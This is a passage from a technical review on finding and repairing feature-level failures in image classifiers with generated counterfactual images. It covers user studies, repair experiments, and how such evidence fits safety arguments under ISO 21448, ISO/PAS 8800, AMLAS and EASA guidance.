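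A dataset can contain a bias that the classifier ignores, so Sixt and colleagues changed one property at a time and measured the effect.

| Property changed | Predictions that flipped | Share of the change in the logit that a linear fit explains |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 93% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 75% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 31% |
| Background | 2.6% | 1% |

Changing the background flipped some predictions, but in no consistent direction, so the researchers counted "irrelevant" as the correct answer for background. Under Detect's definition, a single pair of images is enough to call a feature spurious, so background could count as spurious. A developer reading a report needs to know which definition of "spurious" it uses.

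The study randomly assigned 240 people to one of three kinds of explanation. The first group saw a baseline, a grid of 50 images in five columns, ordered by how strongly the classifier favoured one animal or the other. The second group saw counterfactuals, rows of images in which one animal gradually changed to raise or lower the classifier's logit. The third group saw concepts, sets of images with highlighted regions that an algorithm had grouped together. All participants then said whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. After exclusions, 192 participants remained.

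| | Counterfactuals | Plain grid | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 71 | 59 |
| All properties | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |
| Leg position | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Background | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Block shape | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals did not significantly outperform the grid overall (P = 0.441), and the concepts did worse than guessing. Treating all the answers as independent gives a rough 95% interval for counterfactuals of 2 points worse to 9 points better than the grid. The two may not be equally good, but this rules out a large overall benefit from counterfactuals in this setting, and the grid needs no generator.

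Counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour but made them worse at judging the background, and the overall score does not show these differences. To find out why, the researchers trained a second network to measure each property in the edited images. The background had shifted by 0.045 on a scale of about 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants noticed the background shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Even a slight unintended change can therefore mislead people, which is a practical reason to measure such changes and print the measurements beside the example pairs.

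Parts of the study's design may have favoured the counterfactuals. Two annotators read the participants' written answers and excluded people who had seriously misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers. This removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group but only 9 of the 80 in the grid group. If the counterfactuals confused people, the exclusions hid some of that confusion. Participants also received a list of the five properties, whereas a developer has to think of the right one.

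However, each counterfactual in the study changed legs, colour and shape together. StylEx and Detect change one channel at a time, which might make the separate effects easier to see, but the study didn't test whether single-feature edits would work better than the grid.

The written answers show that many participants expected every image to fit a rule, and decided that colour couldn't matter because they had seen both red and blue Peekies. Most of them missed the colour bias. Reporting a failure rate, such as 12 of 100 faces, may prevent this mistake because readers can see from the start that the feature affects the result without deciding every case.

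### Can people say where a model fails on real photographs?

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) studied the same problem with an object detector and ordinary photographs. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, sorted the detector's errors into groups called slices. Fifteen participants looked at slices and wrote down where they thought the detector did badly, for example on stop signs in snow. They produced 180 hypotheses, including some from a baseline condition in which they saw randomly chosen errors.

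The researchers checked every hypothesis on further photographs. They used CLIP to rank images of the object by how well they matched the description. Then they went through the top of the ranking by hand and kept up to 40 that really matched. The performance gap is

gap = accuracy on photographs of the object in general − accuracy on photographs that match the description.

A hypothesis counts as correct if the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 20 percentage points.

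People formed correct hypotheses more often with the two algorithms than with random errors. But the number of images in a slice that fitted a hypothesis was not significantly associated with whether the hypothesis was correct. Different people also often drew different conclusions from the same slice.

A slice of failures that share a feature can be misleading. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 100 stop signs in snow and 90 of 900 elsewhere. It fails on 10% of both, so snow makes no difference. An algorithm could still group the ten snowy failures together, and anyone who looked only at those would say that the detector fails in snow, because they wouldn't see the 90 snowy signs it detected. SeFaR's blue cars raised the same problem, since blue was common among the failures but painting cars blue caused relatively few.

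A report based on edited pairs avoids part of this difficulty because it includes the seed images that the classifier got right and gives the failure rate for a deliberate change. The name of the change can still be wrong. Johnson and colleagues warn that acting on an incorrect hypothesis wastes effort and may make the model worse on other groups.

### Can the method find a planted fault?

The results of a user study depend on both the report and the reader. Speth, Jasper and colleagues, in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, tested the report alone. They trained a traffic-sign classifier on data in which signs with bright surroundings tended to be mislabeled. In all, about 10% of the training images were mislabeled. They then searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder for images that the classifier got wrong, and grouped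 these failures by their latent codes.

For one type of sign, the search produced a large group of 385 failures. To see whether it matched the planted fault, Speth and colleagues averaged the codes of generated signs with bright surroundings and compared this average with the centre of the group. The two differed by at most 0.41 in any of the 16 coordinates. For a classifier without the fault, the nearest group was more than 1.09 away. The image at the centre of the large group had bright surroundings, so a developer would have had a fair chance of naming the fault from it. The method gave similar results for digits with a planted fault on thick strokes.

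This is good evidence that latent codes can help developers find a real fault under favourable conditions. The researchers chose brightness and thickness partly because the autoencoders had already encoded them. The fault also lowered validation accuracy from 98.5% to 86.9%, so a developer would have known something was wrong. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the autoencoder's images were too blurred to use.

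None of these experiments involved observing developers as they debugged their own models. Balayn and Yang point out in *Faulty or Ready?* that researchers know little about how practitioners search for failures in vision models. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues similarly note that people often present explanations as obvious debugging tools without knowing which kinds help at which step.

### Detect's repair experiment

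People may not act on a defect even after they find it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. For a developer who does act, the obvious remedy is to train on the images that exposed the failure.

Chen and colleagues tried this on the ResNet50 eyeglasses classifier. They built a training set of 80% original photographs and 20% images from Detect, then retrained only the last layer at a low learning rate for at most 20 passes through the data. For testing, they held out a fifth of the generated images that the vision-language model had relabelled.

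| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out generated images | 0.935 | 1.000 |
| Standard test photographs | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The retrained classifier learned to give Detect's images the labels that Detect assigns them, and it lost no measurable accuracy on ordinary photographs. These results do not establish that it now makes fewer mistakes on real faces.

The training and test images came from the same generator. If StyleGAN2 draws the edge of a half-removed frame in a characteristic way, the classifier can learn that pattern and score perfectly without getting better at classifying photographs. The researchers also split the images at random, and they don't describe any step to keep variants of the same face together. If variants ended up in both sets, part of the test would repeat the training data.

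The labels came from a single vision-language model. If that model consistently labels very thin frames "no glasses", retraining would teach the classifier the same mistake, and the held-out test would count it as correct.

The perfect score also isn't evidence that eyebrow height or clothing stopped influencing the classifier. The held-out images were relabelled ones, and Detect relabels an image only if a relevant feature changed, so the score covers only faces whose glasses changed. Repeating the search for spurious channels on the retrained classifier would have tested directly whether eyebrow height and clothing still influenced it.

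The same search would also have been a harder test, because it would have looked for failures near the new boundary. Detect moved each of these images just far enough to change the original classifier's answer, so a small shift in the boundary could be enough to get them all right. Even the original classifier agreed with the vision-language model on 93.5% of the held-out images, so most of its changed answers had been correct by that standard.

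The unchanged score on photographs doesn't show whether the repair fixed these failures. A classifier with an accuracy of 0.997 makes three errors per 1,000 photographs. If only a few of the test photographs show glasses together with raised eyebrows, fixing every failure of that kind would barely change the score.

Finally, the experiment has no control. Retraining the last layer on unedited generated faces, with correct labels, might also have raised the score, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from varying particular features and how much from training on generated images in general.

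Zohdinasab reports a related result for DeepAtash, a test generator that looks for failures with feature values the user specifies, such as bold and broken digits. Fine-tuning on its images improved models on the targeted features without making them worse elsewhere. Choosing the target in advance makes the claim clearer than one about a mixed set of generated images. The claim still applies only to features as the generator produces them until someone tests it on inputs from other sources.

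### Repairs on real photographs

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, come closer to the test that Detect's experiment lacks. Their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), works in rounds:

1. Take a training image and choose a different answer as the target.
2. Use a diffusion model to edit the image until the classifier gives the target answer.
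3. Show both images to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier, and start the next round with the new version.

Suppose a classifier for blond hair is trained on data with very few blond men. It may treat a masculine face as evidence against blond hair. When the method edits an image of a blond woman so that the classifier outputs "not blond", the result may be a blond man. The teacher labels this image "blond" because the hair is still blond, and it is added to the training data with that label. The added images make up for the shortage of blond men that caused the problem, and nobody has to suspect gender beforehand.

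The teacher can be a person, but most large experiments need an automatic one, such as a classifier trained on data without the spurious correlation. A real project usually won't have such a classifier, because a project that had one wouldn't need to repair its model.

Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets. One uses celebrity photographs to which they added a copyright tag whose visibility varies with smiling. Another uses the existing correlation between blond hair and gender in the photographs. A third contains tissue samples from several hospitals, whose scanners and stains leave traces that a cancer classifier can exploit. The other two contain artificial squares and microscope images of rat ovaries. They report more balanced accuracy across groups than with competing repair methods, with the largest gains when training data were scarce and the spurious correlation was strong.

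These datasets allow a much better test of repair, because real photographs of blond men exist and a researcher can add or remove a copyright tag without a generator. The results support retraining on counterexamples in general. They don't show that reports from a StyleGAN search lead to the same improvement, since CFKD edits whole images and doesn't require identifying the feature that changed.

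The paper also explains why an ordinary validation set is a poor guide to repair. If the validation photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, they probably contain the same correlation, so a classifier that relies on it will score well. CFKD chooses among retrained versions by feedback accuracy, the share of new counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the class really changed. This measure is useful during development, but as final evidence it has the same weakness as Detect's held-out images, because the same generator and teacher produce both the retraining data and the evaluation data.

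### A procedure for a team

The weaknesses in these studies suggest how a team could handle a report that attributes an eyeglasses classifier's failures to raised eyebrows. All numbers below are invented.

1. Confirm the feature on real images before changing the classifier. The team photographs 100 people who wear glasses, each with a relaxed face and with raised eyebrows, and keeps the lighting, camera and position the same. Suppose the classifier fails only with raised eyebrows for nine people, only with a relaxed face for one, in both photographs for two and in neither for 88. The ten people whose results differ carry the information. If eyebrows made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of nine to one or more extreme would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test.

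Staged photographs also have off-target changes, because raising the eyebrows wrinkles the forehead and widens the eyes. These changes probably differ from the ones the generator makes, so agreement between the two sources is stronger evidence than more images from either.

When staging is impossible, as with a snowstorm or a rare disease, the team can collect existing photographs, as Johnson and colleagues did. Forty photographs give only a rough estimate. If the classifier gets 20 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 35% to 65%. If the failure doesn't appear on real images, the generator is probably the cause, and the team should check this before retraining.

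2. Look for the cause in the training data. The team labels eyebrow position in a sample of the training photographs and counts the combinations. Scaled up to the whole set, the counts might be:

   | | Glasses | No glasses | Share with glasses |
   |---|---|---|---|
   | Raised eyebrows | 120 | 9,400 | 1.3% |
   | Relaxed eyebrows | 5,880 | 84,600 | 6.5% |

Here glasses are five times less common among people with raised eyebrows, so a classifier could have learned to treat raised eyebrows as evidence against glasses. The remedy is to collect more photographs of people with both. The team should also check the labels on the 120 photographs. If many of them wrongly say "no glasses", the problem resembles the fault that Speth and colleagues planted, and correcting labels will help more than adding images. If neither explanation fits, the cause may be in the pretrained layers or in another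 feature that accompanies raised eyebrows.

3. Retrain with a control. One version gets the new photographs of people with glasses and raised eyebrows. Another gets the same number of new photographs of people with glasses and relaxed faces. If both improve equally, the extra pictures of glasses helped and the eyebrows were beside the point. The team should repeat each run with several random seeds. Retraining the last layer is a cheap first attempt, but it can only change how the classifier weighs the properties that earlier layers already extract. If those layers mix the eyebrows with the top of the frames, the whole network will need training.

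Generated images can supplement real photographs when those are scarce. People should check the labels of the generated images and keep all variants of one seed together in either the training set or the test set.

4. Retest on images from an independent source. The team photographs a new group of people with a different camera, and someone who doesn't know the classifiers' answers labels the pictures. The old and new classifiers then run on the same photographs, which allows the same paired comparison as in the first step. The team also tests the ordinary photographs again, along with groups that the new training data might have harmed, such as people with raised eyebrows and no glasses.

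5. Search the new classifier for failures from the beginning. It may have stopped using eyebrow height and started to rely more on the shape of the frames. The original list of failures can't reveal this, because the search that produced it was aimed at the old classifier. A different generator or image editor makes the second search more informative, since it won't repeat all the off-target changes of the first.

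## Using feature-level failures as evidence in a safety argument

A safety argument sets out why the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated setting, with evidence for each step. Engineers also call it an assurance argument. For an image classifier, the argument needs four things from testing: the conditions in which the classifier fails dangerously, how often each condition occurs in use, the failure rate in each, and grounds for thinking that the list isn't missing any. If the conditions don't overlap and together cover every input, the overall failure rate is

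P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition).

Searching with a generator identifies some of the conditions under which a network fails, such as thin strokes, and measures failure rates on generated images. A safety argument also needs separate evidence of how often those conditions occur in use, and grounds for believing that the list of conditions is complete.

### How a wrong name changes the estimate

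Suppose that 2% of the digits a classifier reads in use have thin strokes. It misreads 30% of these and 0.5% of all other digits, so its overall failure rate is

0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0109, or 1.09%.

Now suppose that the latent direction for thin strokes also lowered the contrast, and that low contrast caused the failures. The 30% rate then belongs to low-contrast digits, which make up 10% of inputs:

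0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.005 = 0.0345, or 3.45%.

Both calculations use the same test results. The tester looked up how often the wrong feature occurs, so they underestimated the failure rate by a factor of three.

The wrong name also leads the team to target the wrong feature when it repairs the network. Suppose the team reduces the failure rate on thin strokes to 0.5% and expects the overall rate to fall to 0.5% too. If thickness and contrast vary independently, only a tenth of the thin digits have low contrast, and these make up 0.2% of all inputs. Fixing those lowers the true failure rate from 3.45% to 3.39%.

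A random sample of real inputs would reveal the mistake. Among 1,000 digits from actual use, the thin-stroke explanation predicts about 11 errors and the low-contrast explanation predicts about 35, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Splitting the failure rate by feature is useful even when a random sample gives the overall rate directly. Le Coz and colleagues point out that an overall score can rank competing classifiers without identifying the inputs on which each one fails. The split also lets a team recalculate the rate when conditions change. If the thin-stroke explanation is right and the classifier moves to a country where 8% of digits have thin strokes, its failure rate should rise to 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.92 × 0.005 = 2.86%.

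### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

The main standards for this kind of argument come from the car industry. ISO 21448 covers driving systems that can behave dangerously even when nothing has broken, because their specification has gaps or their performance has limits. ISO (2022) calls these gaps and limits functional insufficiencies. A triggering condition is a specific part of a scenario that sets off the dangerous behaviour. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The functional insufficiency is the system's poor perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

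A feature-level failure has the same two parts, but under ISO's definitions it is only a *potential* triggering condition until someone establishes that it can lead to hazardous behaviour. A wrong answer from one component is an "output insufficiency", which contributes to hazardous behaviour alone or together with errors elsewhere in the vehicle. A report from Detect therefore gives the safety team candidates to investigate. To confirm one, the team has to reproduce the failure on real images and show what the vehicle would do as a result. SeFaR's reports are closer to confirmation because its oracle is a driving rule, but it applies the rule to single images, not to a moving vehicle.

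ISO 21448 has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. *Driving safety forward*, a summary from the British standards body BSI, describes verification test cases that cover each identified insufficiency together with its triggering conditions. Pairs of generated images could serve as some of these test cases, which belong to the known scenarios, but the pairs are much weaker evidence about unknown scenarios.

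The final judgement depends on an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which a team might derive from traffic statistics. A validation target is the test result that would support the claim that the system meets this criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length. Failures per 100 generated seeds can't be compared with either figure without an estimate of exposure. ISO also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the 1.09% above is only a failure rate. Misreading a speed limit and misreading a parking sign may be equally likely but differ greatly in risk.

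The 2022 edition is still the published one. ISO began studying a working draft of its replacement on 3 July 2026.

### Known insufficiencies in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 to AI components. It leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level standards. Because AI applications vary so widely, it focuses on how to build an assurance argument for a particular project rather than setting detailed requirements for every product. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends deriving safety requirements for the AI from several sources, including the definition of the input space, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found during operation.

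*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example with a traffic-sign detector. The documents the developers must produce include a list of the AI system's known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space to which they apply. A feature-level failure report fits in this list better than anywhere else in the standards. The developers must also tell the vehicle-level team if the component meets a safety requirement for only part of its input space.

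In the example, the detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sun is low in 3% of these frames. The detector finds the sign in 70% of low-sun frames and 97% of the others, or 96.2% overall. It meets the requirement but misses the sign in 30% of low-sun frames. Once the vehicle-level team knows this, it can compensate, for example by checking the detector's output against a map of known signs.

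Hawkins also describes parts of the system that a test on single images leaves out. The vehicle sees each sign in many frames and can combine the results. If the detector missed 30% of low-sun frames and the misses were independent, it would miss ten in a row about six times in a million. But the sun stays low for the whole approach, so whatever hides the sign in one frame may hide it in all ten, and the chance of missing the sign in all ten could be as high as 30%. The tester needs image sequences to measure that chance.

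Preprocessing may also even out the lighting and reject frames that are too dark or noisy before they reach the detector. A tester who feeds dark generated images straight to the detector may therefore report failures that could never happen in the vehicle, or miss failures that the preprocessing causes.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into target error rates for the AI component. It argues that this hasn't happened for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. Without those targets, a team that finds the detector misses 30% of low-sun frames can't say whether that is too many.

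ISO/PAS 8800 will change soon. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October it registered two parts of a full international standard to follow it. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will define the terms and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements, leaving the details for machine learning to later parts. A technical report under way since June 2026 may bear more directly on testing. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

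### AMLAS and the aviation guidance

Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), published in 2021 by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, is a method for building the safety argument, not a standard. Its six stages cover the argument's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the data stage, developers must justify that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. A feature-level report can show where the data fall short, for example when very few training photographs combine glasses with raised eyebrows. At the verification stage, the test data must be separate from the data used in development, so images used to retrain the model can't be included. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, still cites the 2021 version.

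The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Among other challenges, the paper addresses whether the data for training and verification are complete and representative. Developers first define the operating conditions in which the machine-learning part must work, called its operational design domain. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), this domain has to guide how they select, collect and prepare the data. If a feature-level report shows failures in a range inside the domain, the developers have to fix the model, add a safeguard or narrow the domain.

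In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. A feature search is mainly useful for the edge cases.

EASA's newer documents are still proposals. The agency proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second regulatory proposal for 2026.

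### What these documents have on generated data

ISO 21448 lists simulation as an example of a validation measure and the injection of potential triggering conditions as an example of a test. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause comparing virtual with physical testing. The contents list of its final draft also includes "Interpretable latent features" and "Augmentation of data" under safety measures for training, so these probably concern the model under development and not a separate test generator. None of the headings mentions test images from a generative model. AMLAS allows developers to augment their data when real examples would be too dangerous or expensive to collect. EASA's 2026 paper doesn't mention generated images.

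Someone who relies on StyleGAN2 for safety evidence therefore has to justify the generator as a tool, but ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly offers no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. EASA's paper offers a principle for AI-based tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For Detect, either people would have to check the images and the vision-language model's labels, or the team would have to produce evidence that both networks are reliable.

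### What a search on generated images can support

Mozumder and colleagues define robustness as a claim about every image x and every irrelevant feature f on a list. Let N be the network and Δ(x, f) the image x after a change in f. In simplified form, the claim is:

for all x and f, if N meets the requirement on x, then N meets it on Δ(x, f).

One valid counterexample disproves the claim that a network always handles changes in a feature correctly, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove it. A single failure is therefore strong evidence of a weakness if the correct answer is clear and the failure also appears on real images. The failure alone doesn't show that the feature it was attributed to is the cause.

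Finding no failures supports a much weaker conclusion. If 3,000 randomly generated images produce none, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such images is below about 0.1%. But the generator may never produce some of the conditions that occur in use, just as the ordinary StyleGAN2 left out the signs of retinal disease. If m is the share of real inputs that the generator can't produce and u is the upper limit for the rest, all that the tester can say is

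P(failure) ≤ m + (1 − m)u.

With m at 1% and u at 0.1%, the limit is 1.1%. Millions more generated images would lower it to 1% but no further. This assumes that the generator draws the remaining conditions as often as they occur in use, and that the classifier responds to generated images as it does to real ones.

A tester can roughly estimate m by randomly sampling real inputs and searching for a latent code that reproduces each one. If the search fails for six of 300 photographs, m is probably around 2%. The search should cover only codes that the generator would normally draw.

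Failure rates on generated images also differ from rates in use, partly because testers choose how many images of each kind to make. The tests of thin sevens described earlier had 100 images in each range of thickness. Here are the same results with invented frequencies in use:

| Stroke thickness | Failures in tests | Share of inputs in use | Contribution to the failure rate | Contribution at the top of the 95% interval |
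|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.5 pixels | 0 of 100 | 95% | 0% | 3.51% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 pixels | 3 of 100 | 4% | 0.12% | 0.34% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 pixels | 12 of 100 | 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| All | 15 of 300 | 100% | 0.24% | 4.05% |

The classifier failed on 5% of the test images, but its estimated failure rate in use is 0.24%. Adding the upper ends of the three intervals gives a cautious total, since all three rates are unlikely to be that high at once. Most of the uncertainty comes from ordinary strokes because they are so common and had only 100 tests, even though the classifier never failed on them. With 10,000 tests of ordinary strokes and no failures, the total in the last column would fall to 0.57%. A search for failures concentrates on rare conditions, so a team that reuses its results in a safety argument will usually need many more tests of the common ones.

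Weighting by frequency corrects for the mix of images, but not for differences between generated and real images of the same kind. If the classifier fails on 12% of generated thin strokes because the generator breaks them up, no choice of weights will correct the estimated failure rate.

### Simulators and known parameters

A simulator has settings for features such as head angle or lamp position and records their values for every image, so a tester doesn't have to work out what a latent direction controls. ISO 21448 makes the related point that a scene can be described completely only in simulation, because real sensors give an incomplete and possibly wrong picture.

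Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed two methods that show what this adds. The first, HUDD, makes heatmaps of the network's internal activity on images that caused errors, then groups images with similar heatmaps. It doesn't use a simulator to explain the failures. An engineer has to decide what the images in each group have in common, and may pick the wrong feature, as with other clustering methods.

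The second method, SEDE, uses a simulator to describe the groups:

1. Group the real images on which the network failed, using HUDD.
2. For each group, run an evolutionary search over the simulator's settings to find simulated images that resemble it. Include some on which the network fails and some on which it doesn't.
3. Use a rule-learning algorithm to find the ranges of settings that separate the two. A rule might read "head turned more than 40 degrees and lamp on the left".
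4. Generate more images that fit the rule, and retrain the network on them.

SEDE starts from real failures, so each description refers to something that has already gone wrong outside the simulator. The rule is only a correlation, but an engineer can easily test it by turning the simulated head back to 30 degrees, leaving the lamp where it is, and checking whether the network still fails.

Even in a simulator, changing one setting can change several visible features. Moving the lamp, for example, also moves the shadows and alters the contrast, so a failure rule based on lamp position doesn't identify which change caused the error. This often matters less for a safety argument than for debugging. If the network fails when drivers turn their heads beyond 40 degrees, a team can measure how often they do so and use that frequency in the risk calculation, whichever visual cue is responsible.

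Mozumder and colleagues note that simulator-based testing is limited by how realistic the simulator is and which settings it has, while failures in use often come from unexpected variation in weather, lighting or terrain. If a simulator has no setting for dirt on the lens, testers can't use it to attribute a failure to dirt, but an assessor can read the list of settings and notice that dirt is missing. StyleGAN2 has gaps too, but they are harder to find because nobody can list everything that a trained generator fails to produce.

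### What an assessor should ask for

Suppose a developer claims that low sun accounts for missed stop signs in 0.9% of all frames, because low sun occurs in 3% of frames and the detector misses signs in 30% of those. Before accepting the claim, an assessor should ask for the following evidence.

1. **The hazard.** Which safety requirement does the failure affect, and what does the vehicle do when the detector misses the sign in one frame, or in every frame?

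2. **The system as tested.** The tests should cover the version that will go into use, with its preprocessing. Retraining invalidates the old rates.

3. **The generator's gaps.** The developer should go through the operational design domain and mark the conditions that the generator or simulator can't produce. Each of these needs evidence from another source.

4. **Off-target changes.** The developer should provide measurements at the step size used in the tests, and a random sample of image pairs for the assessor to inspect.

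5. **Failure rates on fresh seeds.** These should come with intervals, the number of seeds and the number of features screened.

6. **Confirmation on real images.** The photographs should come from a source that supplied neither the detector's training data nor the generator's.

7. **The frequency in use.** The 3% figure needs a source and an interval, and must use the same definition of low sun as the tests. If the tests put the sun below 10 degrees and the traffic survey counted everything below 20, multiplying the two figures gives a meaningless result.

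8. **A comparison with real errors.** On a random sample from actual use, does the total error rate match the prediction? The developer should also report how many of the errors involve a condition on the list. If 40 real errors include 15 with none of the listed conditions, the list is incomplete.

9. **Checks on the tools.** Who verified the generated images and their labels, and how often did those people disagree with the vision-language model?

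10. **A plan for operation.** The developer should monitor how often low sun occurs and how often the detector then fails, and state in advance which changes would require a new calculation.
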